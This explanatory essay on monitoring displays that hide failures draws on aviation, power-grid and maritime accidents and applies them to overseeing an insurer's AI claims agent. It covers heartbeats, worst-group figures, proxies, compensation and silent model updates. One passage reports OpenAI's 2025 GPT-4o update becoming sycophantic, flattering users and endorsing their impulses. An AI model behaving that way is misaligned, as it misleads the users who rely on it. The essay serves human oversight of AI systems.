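There is a strong case that training and crew behaviour mattered more than the display. When the BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side but its altitude and nose angle hardly changed. In 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and similar A340s, the aircraft stayed within safe limits. The stall warning on flight 447 also worked correctly for 54 seconds while the airframe shook as it does in a stall, and neither co-pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking. Neither had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. According to AINonline, the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said that simply pushing the nose down after the shaking began would have recovered the aircraft.

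But the earlier cases also count against the design. None of the 13 crews appears to have applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not identify the problem. The stall warning went off in nine cases. In a wider set of 17 events, the warning surprised many crews, who tended to regard it as inconsistent with everything else they saw. At cruising speed in alternate law, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold, so turbulence can set off the warning briefly when the aircraft is in no danger. People stop believing alarms that are often false. The BEA concluded that other crews might well have ignored the first brief warnings on flight 447 too. That finding doesn't extend to the 54-second warning, and in the earlier cases five crews did respond to a stall warning by deliberately descending.

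The stall warning was also hard to notice. A red and black strip on the speed scale normally marks the stall, but it disappears when the computers reject the speed data, so the only warning was a sound. Another alert tone had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The aircraft did not display the angle of attack. The pilot may even have thought he was flying too fast, since he could have mistaken the shaking and the noise of the air for signs of high speed.

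The pilot's inputs caused the stall, and the display did little to help the crew recognise it. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal, and both companies said they would appeal. The ruling settles little about the display's role. The court said the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*.

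### What changed by 2012

The first changes were to the probes. Air France had already begun replacing the type that iced up, and had finished the first aircraft two days before the accident. It finished the rest of the fleet by 11 June 2009. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then banned that type from A330s and A340s and allowed at most one probe of the replacement type on each aircraft. Air France fitted probes from another maker, Goodrich, in two of the three positions in August 2009 and in the third by February 2010.

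Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. Airbus recommended similar training to airlines. In December 2010, EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeed readings had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds, because the autopilot might act on readings that agreed with each other but were wrong.

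None of the changes the BEA listed in July 2012 altered the display. The BEA recommended that EASA consider a dedicated warning when computers detect the underlying fault, and a visual stall warning to accompany the audible one. It also wanted EASA to review the 60-knot rule and how the flight director bars reappeared, and to have the bars disappear or give correct guidance during a stall warning. It asked both EASA and its American counterpart to evaluate requiring an angle-of-attack indicator.

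### The 2003 blackout: an alarm program that stopped quietly

On 14 August 2003 a power failure hit areas of the United States and Canada with a population of about 50 million. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It began in Ohio on the network of the utility FirstEnergy, whose operators supervised the grid through a computer system that collected readings and raised alarms.

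At 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new readings piled up behind it. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data, so the operators could still look up the state of any line. But they had too many lines and readings to check one by one, so they relied on alarms and took the lack of them to mean that the grid was fine.

At 14:41 the main server failed and a backup took over. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. With both servers down, paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens stayed at the last valid reading, and nobody seems to have noticed the flat lines.

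At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt transmission line, one of the network's main routes, touched an overgrown tree and shut down. Three minutes later the computer staff finished restarting the main server. The start-up checks showed that every program was running, so the staff concluded that they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program, though running, was still frozen. Contact with trees shut down two more 345-kilovolt lines, at 15:32 and 15:41, and at 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working. Fixing them required a complete restart. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information while the computers were down.

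People outside the control room had seen signs of trouble much earlier. A neighbouring utility reported that a line had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Calls from regional grid coordinators and a nuclear plant also failed to alert the operators, whose own screens showed no alarms. An operator did not compare a caller's report with the actual state of the equipment until the neighbouring utility reported that a line had disconnected and stayed disconnected.

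NERC, the council that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, listed the lack of any way to detect an alarm failure first among the causes. It also pointed out that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have arrived in the hour and a half before the operators became suspicious, so the silence was evidence of a failure. If "scores" means 40 alarms in 90 minutes, arriving independently at a steady rate, the chance of no alarm in *t* minutes is e^(−40*t*/90), which is about 1% for ten minutes and 1 in 7,000 for twenty. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this. But the first line went down 51 minutes after the program stalled, and a simple timer could have raised suspicion well before then.

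NERC lists overgrown trees as a separate, equally necessary cause, which better alarms would not have fixed. But better alarms would have given the operators an hour to act between the first line failure and the shutdown of another line at 16:05. After that, the spreading failures would have been difficult or impossible to stop.

### The Royal Majesty: an estimate that looked like a measurement

A display can also hide missing information by showing an estimate in its place. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

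The ship's GPS receiver had switched from satellite positions to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, using the ship's course and speed. Wind and current push a ship away from this estimate, and the error can keep growing. The main console kept showing positions with no visible change and no message to the crew. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the console's manufacturer, explains that the data format connecting the two devices included a marker for valid or invalid positions, but the ship's autopilot did not check it.

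The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that did not depend on GPS and should have been reasonably accurate in those waters. Nobody had configured the autopilot to compare the GPS and Loran-C positions. The NTSB concluded that an alarm triggered by a difference between them might have prevented the accident, but it could not be certain, because the second officer had not acted on several other signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB also blamed the officers' excessive reliance on automation and the cruise line's failure to train them adequately.

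The letter recommended that every customer have a failure modes and effects analysis (a formal version of the failure table) done for its own ship. Equipment varies from ship to ship, and parts that work properly alone can fail in combination. An insurer that buys its agent, logging service and dashboard from three suppliers has the same problem.

### When the insurer's monitoring stops

Suppose the insurer's agent starts work at 9:00 and the program that writes its log stalls at 10:14. The agent doesn't need the log to do its job, so it goes on settling about 21 claims a minute. The dashboard takes its figures from the log. This is what two versions of it might show at 11:00:

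| Item | Display that hides the loss | Display that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled today | 1,542 | 1,542 logged by 10:14; the claims queue shows 2,500 settled |
| Failed payment calls, last 15 minutes | 0 | Unknown since 10:14 |
| Payments with no fraud result | 0 | Unknown since 10:14 |
| Flood-accuracy alarm | Off | On at 10:14; no data since |
| Logging | No entry | Last test record 46 minutes ago; one is due every minute |

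The bottom row is a heartbeat, a signal sent at fixed intervals so that a missing one reveals a failure. A heartbeat that only shows that a program is running would not have helped at FirstEnergy, where the frozen alarm program passed that check. A better heartbeat would test the whole route by sending a dummy record with a known error through the insurer's logging system once a minute, while a separate program checks that the error comes out at the other end. After a restart, the same test would show whether the repair had worked. The separate program should run on another machine, because a backup that copies the first system can also copy its fault. Warnings about a missing heartbeat should go to the two supervisors as well as the engineers.

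This partly answers Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm has failed. Two programs can each raise an alarm if the other stops responding, but the screen may also freeze, so it needs a visible element that changes only when new data arrive. A spinning icon that the browser animates by itself doesn't meet this need because, like FirstEnergy's scrolling paper, it can keep moving after the data stop.

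Each figure also needs a timestamp showing when it was measured, since the time of the last screen refresh doesn't show how old the data is. The acceptable age ranges from seconds for the bank's success code to a day for its payment record, so the display should mark a figure as stale when it passes the limit for its row.

The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its data as invalid, but the mark never reached the officers. Software often loses such marks during a calculation. For example, a program that counts errors in an empty log returns zero, which then looks like a measurement. Showing the number of claims behind each figure helps, because "0 errors in 0 claims" is hard to mistake for success. If the dashboard fills gaps with estimates, it should label them and draw them differently, for example as a dashed line. The gap between 10:14 and the repair should stay visible on the charts after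 logging resumes.

"Unknown" needs its own word and colour, and should never be shown as green, zero or a blank space, which can also mean that all is well. It should not appear for every brief interruption, though, or supervisors will learn to ignore it. The insurer could allow two missed heartbeats from the log before the display changes, and then require several minutes of good data before it changes back. EASA's 30-second rule for the autopilot follows the same principle.

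The 60-knot rule has a close counterpart in monitoring software. Suppose the alarm for flood-claim accuracy works only if the claims handler has checked at least 20 claims in the past day. The alarm is on because the handler keeps finding errors. The handler then moves to other work, the number of recent checks drops below 20, and the alarm disappears from the screen. It returns when the handler starts checking again. A manager who wants fewer alarms therefore has a reason to leave claims unchecked. An alarm should clear only when new evidence shows that the problem has ended. If the evidence stops, the alarm should stay on with a note that the data are missing.

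A cross-check helps only if the two sources can fail separately. Two charts drawn from the same log will always match, and the A330's three identical probes iced up within seconds of each other. In the table, the claims queue has its own count, which shows that 958 claims are missing from the log. Phone calls from customers are another independent source. If a customer complains that a payment has not arrived and the dashboard shows no problem, the supervisor should be able to open the bank's record of that payment in a click or two. FirstEnergy's operators had accurate line data but did not look at them for most of an hour.

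The insurer must also decide beforehand what the agent may do while nobody can monitor it. The agent usually settles 50 flood claims an hour. If its accuracy on them has fallen to 70%, about 15 of those decisions will be wrong. Stopping everything would delay 1,250 customers an hour, most of whom would have received a correct decision. A reasonable compromise is to hold flood claims and large payments and let the agent settle the rest.

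If the agent stops and hands its work to a person, the handover message should begin with the earliest fault the software detected. Suppose the agent loses access to customers' policy records. The message should state that no policy records have arrived since 10:14, that the agent has decided 30 claims without them, and that the first step is to hold payment on those claims. It should also state which information is still reliable. A message reporting only that the task has ended, the retry limit has been reached and 12 claims need attention would describe the fault's consequences and omit the fault itself.

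Often the software cannot identify the root cause, and a wrong guess could mislead the supervisor. The A330's computers could not detect ice in the probes, but they could detect that the airspeeds disagreed, and a message reporting the disagreement would have been accurate. The message should also preserve the order of events for anyone who arrives late. A supervisor who comes back from a break at 11:00 needs to see that the flood alarm was on at 10:14 and has received no data since.

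## Choosing summary figures that do not average a failure away

A dashboard can look normal during a failure even when all its data are present, current and valid, because a handful of figures leaves out most of the information about 10,000 decisions. An average can hide failures in a small group, and a combined score can let good results offset bad ones. The dashboard may show something easy to measure, such as uptime, instead of correctness. An outcome can also stay level only because the system is working harder to maintain it.

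### Small groups in large averages

On the day the form changes, the insurer's agent gets 120 flood claims wrong instead of 12. Accuracy across all 10,000 claims falls only from 97.0% to 95.9%. A display that is green whenever overall accuracy is at least 95% stays green all day, and would do so even if the agent got half of the flood claims wrong.

| Accuracy on flood claims | Wrong flood claims | Overall accuracy | Display |
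|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 12 | 97.0% | Green |
| 70% | 120 | 95.9% | Green |
| 47% | 212 | 95.0% | Green |
| 0% | 400 | 93.1% | No longer green |

The change in the overall figure is the group's share of all claims multiplied by the change within the group. Here that is 4% × 27 points, or about 1.1 points.

A threshold of 96.5% would catch this failure if the insurer knew the accuracy of all 10,000 decisions, but it has to estimate that accuracy from the claims that a person checks. If the handler who checks 40 flood claims a day picked 40 from all the day's claims instead, the expected number of errors would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 rather than to 12, and nobody could distinguish so small a rise from chance. The insurer would need about 1,700 checks to detect the drop in overall accuracy four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

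The remedy is a worst-group figure, which shows the accuracy of the worst-performing claim type next to the average. The designer also has to decide what to count, such as requests or users. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, and one of them sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), said this bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, the share reached 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's technical account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), reported that about 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users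 were affected much more than others. These figures are consistent with one another, but a supervisor who saw only the share of requests over the whole month would badly underestimate how many people the bug had reached.

Public availability figures have the same weakness. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident notice from October, includes a standing note that the company reports availability in aggregate across all customer tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's experience may vary. Such a note takes almost no effort to add, and any average on a dashboard could have one.

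### Groups that nobody thought to list

A worst-group figure works only if the failing group is one of the groups on the list. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints about Claude Code, which took until late April to resolve. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to reduce delays.
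- On 26 March it released an update that was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the model worse at coding.

Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither the staff's own use nor the company's evaluations (fixed sets of test tasks) reproduced the problems. For some users the decline was severe. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

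Designers can record enough about each event to regroup the events later, since few would have thought to chart sessions resumed after an hour separately. OpenAI did this in October 2025 while investigating complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its top-line product metrics had given any immediate evidence of a decline. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them. A separate bug, which could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence, affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

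The Codex team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, so the top-line metrics may have been roughly accurate for the service as a whole, but they did not help users who had encountered one of the smaller faults.

The insurer's log should therefore record the claim type, the version of the form, how the customer submitted it, the version of the AI model and the time of day. These details take little storage space. If the new flood form causes trouble only when customers photograph it with a phone, somebody can then find that out in an afternoon.

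### Scores and colours that offset bad with good

A composite score combines several measurements into one number, usually as a weighted average. Suppose the insurer's score gives equal weight to overall accuracy and to the share of claims settled within an hour. On an ordinary day, accuracy is 97.0% and 90% of claims meet the time limit, so the score is 93.5. The display is amber below 95 and green above it. On the day the form changes, wrong flood decisions rise tenfold and overall accuracy drops to 95.9%. A software update on the same day makes the agent faster, and the share of claims settled within an hour rises to 95%. The score rises to about 95.5, so the display turns from amber to green despite the increase in errors.

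Weighting speed and accuracy equally means accepting that a five-point gain in speed more than makes up for a one-point loss in accuracy. Perhaps no one at the insurer would agree to that trade if asked directly.

Adding a component to a score also dilutes the ones already there. Something similar happened in 2025 when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. Developers train such models partly by scoring their answers on several signals, such as correctness and safety, and making high-scoring answers more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them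 or endorsing their doubts and impulses.

A good compromise is to set a minimum for each of the few components that nothing else can make up for, such as the accuracy of each claim type and the share of payments that reach the right account, and to average the rest. This is better than giving the overall colour the status of the worst component. If a display has 20 components and each is red 2% of the time, independently of the others, that colour will be red a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and supervisors would soon stop reacting to it. The display should also name any component that has fallen below its minimum, so that a supervisor sees "Flood decisions: 12 wrong of 40" instead of just a red square and knows where to start investigating.

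Colour also hides how far a figure is from its threshold. Accuracies of 95.1% and 99.9% look identical in green, so the display should keep the number visible next to the colour.

### Measures that stand in for correctness

Correctness takes a lot of work to measure, so dashboards often show a proxy, a quantity that is easier to collect and usually moves with correctness. Uptime, speed and completion rate are common proxies. On the day of the new form, the insurer's agent is up for all eight hours and settles all 10,000 claims, so its uptime and completion rate are both 100%. These figures help detect a crash, but they don't show whether the agent's decisions were right.

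Some proxies improve when the system fails. If customers rate the agent straight after each decision, for example, a flood claimant who is overpaid by £2,000 is likely to give it five stars.

OpenAI met this problem when it tested the sycophantic update. Before release, it gave the new model to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. The company's offline evaluations, which it describes as a proxy for usefulness, also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday the company began a full rollback to the previous version,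 which took about 24 hours.

The users' ratings accurately recorded what users liked, but they were poor evidence about sycophancy because people enjoy being agreed with. The company has since promised to hold back a release over qualitative concerns even when its metrics look good. That is sensible, although a single case chosen with hindsight cannot show how often testers' misgivings are right.

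Evaluations can also miss a failure because they cover too little. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction to keep replies short and found no decline in quality. When it later used a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. The company now plans to run a broad set for every change to such instructions, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

The insurer can keep its proxies under literal labels, such as "claims settled" and "customer rating on the day". Next to each, it needs a direct check of correctness, such as the handler's sample, done by someone who does not gain from a generous decision. If the two conflict, a person should look at individual claims before deciding which to trust.

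### China Airlines 006: a steady aircraft and a turning wheel

When a system compensates for a fault, even a direct measure of the outcome can look normal. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic controllers could camouflage faults in this way. An autopilot hid a fault this way on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, on 19 February 1985.

The aircraft was at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, the engine lost power completely. The three remaining engines pushed unevenly, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. This autopilot could not move the rudder and could only roll the aircraft to the left, turning the control wheel in front of the captain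 as it did so.

The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how the outcome and the effort diverged. The last column below divides the wheel's angle by the autopilot's limit of 22.9°.

| Time | Angle of the wings | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 2° left | 7° left | 31% |
| 10:13:10 | 3° left | About 20° left | 87% |
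| 10:13:43 | About 3° left | 22.9° left | 100% |
| 10:13:58 | Level | Still near the limit | About 100% |
| 10:14:33 | 23° right | 22° left | 96% |

For more than a minute the wings hardly moved while the autopilot applied more and more correction. Once it reached its limit, it could not counter any further increase in the imbalance, and the aircraft began to roll. At 10:14:50 the captain switched the autopilot off to lower the nose faster and regain speed. By then the aircraft was banked 64° to the right. It rolled onto its back and fell about 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and large pieces of the tail had broken off.

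The crew knew that the engine had failed, but the autopilot masked how close the aircraft was to going out of control. According to the NTSB, until about 10:14 the captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, gave little cause for concern, and the heading had changed by only about 4°. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only cockpit sign that control was getting worse was the wheel, which was not among the instruments a pilot regularly scans.

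The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, rather than on the display. It listed excessive reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. He had been trained to disconnect the autopilot and correct with the rudder. The attitude indicator showed the roll once it began, but he was watching the airspeed. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and both had continued safely to their destinations.

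A better display could still have given him more time. A gauge showing how much of its limit the autopilot was using would have read 87% at 10:13:10, 48 seconds before the wings passed level and 100 seconds before he took over. No one has shown that he would have noticed it, but it would have shown the danger while the aircraft was still flying normally, which the attitude indicator could not do.

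### Retries, fallback models and helpful colleagues

Software engineers deliberately build in compensation. Suppose the insurer's agent uses a program to read scanned forms and can try each form up to five times. If one attempt in ten fails, and attempts fail independently, only one form in 100,000 remains unread. If the failure rate triples to three in ten, about one form in 400 remains unread. The completion rate is still 99.8%, even though the share of forms read at the first attempt has fallen from 90% to 70%. Failures are seldom independent, however. All five attempts may fail on a damaged scan, so retries will protect the insurer less than in this calculation.

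A fallback model is a second AI model, often a cheaper one, that takes over when the main model is slow or unavailable. Every claim still gets a decision, so the completion rate does not change even if the fallback model handles half the claims and makes more mistakes.

People also compensate for faults. A payments clerk may notice that account numbers from the new flood form are often wrong and correct 50 a day before the money goes out. Because customers are paid and the bank's records match, the insurer doesn't find out about the fault until the clerk goes on holiday and nobody corrects the numbers.

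AI companies have missed problems for similar reasons. In a 2025 blog post, *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline users reported that summer, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a test scores only the finished task, a model that makes a mistake and recovers gets full marks. In the 2026 incident, users complained separately that they were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the bug that discarded old reasoning was responsible, since it also stopped the system from reusing stored text. At OpenAI, the average delay had improved, yet Tibo and the Codex team found sessions in which the agent was retrying tasks with increasingly long time limits.

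The remedy is to show measures of effort alongside each outcome. For the insurer, these would include attempts per form, the share of claims settled by the fallback model, computing cost per claim and the number of corrections staff make. If the effort has a known limit, the display should show how much remains before that limit. Recording a correction has to take clerks a few seconds at most, and managers must not treat a high count as evidence of slow work, or clerks will go on fixing errors without recording them.

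A rise in effort is not always a bad sign, because difficult claims take more work and a model that reasons for longer usually gives better answers. A fall in effort can therefore be a bad sign, as Anthropic found after it lowered the default amount of reasoning in March 2026. A change in either direction is a reason to look at some claims.

### What to put on the main screen

Averages also conceal errors that cancel out. If the agent overpays 60 flood customers by £500 and underpays another 60 by £500, the average payment does not change. A distribution chart, which shows how many payments were wrong by each amount, would have a hump on either side of zero. An average waiting time of ten minutes can likewise include a few hundred customers who waited all day. If there is no room for a chart, the display can give the typical value and the worst 1%.

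Showing everything takes a lot of staff time and produces many false leads. Suppose the insurer handles 25 types of claim. Checking 40 claims of each type every day would mean 1,000 checks, which at ten minutes each would occupy about 21 handlers. Even if the agent were right 97% of the time on every type, at least one type would have four or more errors in its sample on more than half of all days. If the display highlighted a type only when it had eight or more errors, chance alone would trigger a highlight on fewer than one day in a thousand. The display would still catch a fall to 70% accuracy about 94% of the time.

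A cheaper plan uses two handlers. One checks flood claims every day, and the other checks a different type each day, covering the remaining 24 types in 24 working days. Theft claims might then go almost five weeks without a check, so the insurer would have to rely on complaints and effort measures to detect a failure between checks.

The main screen can then be small, with the detail one click away:

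| Main screen | Ordinary day | Day of the new form | A click opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 10,000 | 10,000 | Claims by type and outcome |
| Worst claim type checked | Theft: 2 wrong of 40 | Flood: 12 wrong of 40 | The wrong decisions, next to the handler's |
| Flood forms needing a second reading | 10% | 30% | The pages the program could not read |
| Staff corrections to payments | 3 | 50 | Each correction and its reason |

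Overall accuracy is missing because the insurer cannot measure it well enough for a daily figure to be useful, but it could appear in a monthly report. Detail on demand works only if something on the main screen prompts the supervisor to ask for it, and FirstEnergy's operators had no such prompt in 2003.

### Showing the relationships that should hold

An alternative to choosing better summary figures is ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed to help operators deal with events that no designer had foreseen. The designer works out the relationships that must hold in a healthy system, from its overall purpose down to its individual parts, then draws them so that a broken one is easy to see. For the insurer, one bar could show the money the agent has approved and another the money the bank has confirmed, with payments still in transit stacked on top. If the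 bars differ in height, money has gone astray, whatever the reason.

The evidence for ecological displays is encouraging but narrow. The nuclear simulator study found that they helped with unanticipated events, but it compared them only with displays that pictured the plant's pipes and equipment. It does not show that an ecological display would work better than a good overview with worst-group figures.

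An ecological display would also miss some failures of AI systems. Water and energy obey conservation laws, so a leak always upsets a balance somewhere. The insurer has a few rules that are just as firm: every claim has one outcome, and no payment may exceed the policy's limit. But an agent can wrongly refuse a flood claim without breaking any of them. The display would be good at exposing lost claims and missing money, but the insurer would still need a person to judge whether the decisions were right.

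### What overseers asked for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops to find out what overseers wanted. The 12 participants had experience grading students' work in psychology or computer science. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, then designed a better interface on paper.

Most participants began by grading every answer again and comparing their marks with the system's. They had less than 15 seconds for each answer, and they found the approach inefficient. Several were frustrated or felt they were doing extra work. One said the layout of the answers had made them return to their old grading habits.

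All four groups wanted ways to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones. They suggested looking first at unusual answers, tests with no marks or full marks, and students who had narrowly failed. Participants also asked to see the system's confidence, its accuracy and the parts of an answer that had determined its mark. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each test because it would have encouraged people to grade everything again. Others wanted progress bars, reminders to take a break and a place to share strange answers with colleagues.

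These requests fit an overview with detail on demand. They also suggest that a screen's layout affects what people think their job is. Putting an "approve" button next to each of 10,000 claims encourages a supervisor to settle claims. But Faas and colleagues did not test whether the proposed interfaces helped anyone catch more errors, and a dozen people aged 20 to 32 are a small sample from which to generalize.

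Letting overseers choose what to inspect is also risky. Some participants discussed concentrating on the tests that were easiest or most enjoyable to check. At the insurer, a tired handler with the same freedom might pick short, tidy claims and avoid the new flood form. Supervisors can sort and filter freely when following up a problem, but a computer should draw the handler's 40 claims at random.

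## Showing that performance is drifting

A handler who checks 40 flood claims measures the agent's accuracy for only one day. To show drift, the display has to compare that day with earlier ones. It can compare the incoming claims, the agent's responses, or the share of decisions that are wrong. Only the share of wrong decisions measures the harm itself, and it usually takes the most time and money to collect.

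### Changes in the claims, the rules and the agent

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022), a guide to monitoring AI in hospitals, distinguishes a change in a model's inputs from a change in how those inputs relate to the right answers. Either can happen while the model stays the same. A system the insurer buys from a supplier can also change, sometimes without notice.

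| What changes | Example at the insurer | How to detect it without knowing the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers start using a new flood form | Compare new claims with old ones |
| Relation between inputs and right answers | New policy terms exclude flooded basements, so a claim that was payable in May is not payable in June | Impossible from the claims and decisions alone |
| The system | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | Give the agent the same test claims before and after |

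Methods that work without correct answers cannot detect the failure in the middle row. If the claims look the same in June as in May and the agent treats them the same way, software has no change to detect, even though many decisions are now wrong. Someone has to check decisions or record in the display that the policy terms have changed.

### Silent updates to the model

A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the disclosures of nine companies that sell access to their models. Eight publish release notes, but at most four document changes in the behaviour of a model that keeps its name. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one described in the company's safety tests.

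DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it in ten documented releases. Customers could read about these updates, but a dashboard showing only the model's name would have shown no change. Companies can also alter the instructions, filters or computing budget around a model. All three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026 were changes of this kind.

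Customers can test for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests one token (a word or part of a word) and records the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. Hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months revealed 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. At the prices assumed in the paper, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service.

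Some providers do not reveal these probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares features of ordinary text samples, such as word count, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also needs only the model's answers. All three methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse at settling claims.

For that, the insurer needs a fixed set of old claims with known right answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring how often two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

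D = share of test claims for which (old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome)

Suppose the insurer runs 500 test claims through both versions, and 20 outcomes change between "pay", "refuse" and "refer to a person", so D is 4%. If 15 of the changes are new mistakes and five are corrections, accuracy has fallen by two percentage points. If ten are new mistakes and ten are corrections, accuracy is unchanged, but ten kinds of customer may now be worse off, and the changed outcomes show which claims to look at. D does not detect a £900 payment that should have been £9,000, because the outcome is "pay" both times, so the insurer also has to check the amounts.

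Old test claims would not have revealed the problem with the new flood form, because none of them used that form. *RADE* therefore recommends adding fresh cases. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes running such tests before adopting an update and blocking any update that fails. That works only if the supplier lets customers stay on the old version. Five of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* document a way to select a fixed version.

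### Comparing new claims with old ones

Banks have long monitored their models' inputs because the outcomes they predict take so long to arrive. A bank that predicts which customers will default in the next 12 months has to wait 12 months to find out whether it was right, but in the meantime it can check whether its customers still resemble those it used to build the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the population stability index as something of an industry standard for this check.

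To calculate the index, an analyst divides the inputs into groups, notes each group's share in a reference period (*q*) and its share now (*p*), and adds up one term per group:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

The index is zero if no share has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change.

Suppose half of the insurer's customers used to claim on its website, 40% by email and 10% by photographing a form. After an advertising campaign, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.22 = 0.32, which counts as a large change, but if the agent reads photographs well, nobody is harmed. Suppose instead that a storm doubles flood claims from 4% of the total to 8%. With claims divided into flood and everything else, the index is only 0.03, although twice as many customers now have the type of claim the agent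 handles worst. On the day of the new form, the mix of claims does not change, so this index is zero.

The fixed thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. With ten equal groups, chance alone typically produces an index of about 0.2 for 40 claims and about 0.001 for 10,000 claims.

A two-sample test takes account of sample size. For a numerical input such as the amount claimed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

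Z = max over all amounts *z* of |F_old(*z*) − F_new(*z*)|

F(*z*) is the share of claims for *z* or less. If 60% of old claims but 45% of new ones are for £1,000 or less, the gap at £1,000 is 15 points. The test takes the largest such gap and gives the probability that chance would produce one at least as large. With very large samples, however, almost any difference is statistically significant. If photographed forms rise from 10% to 11% of 10,000 claims, the change is more than three standard errors, yet it may not matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticise rules of thumb for having little statistical justification and significance tests for being hard to interpret in large samples.

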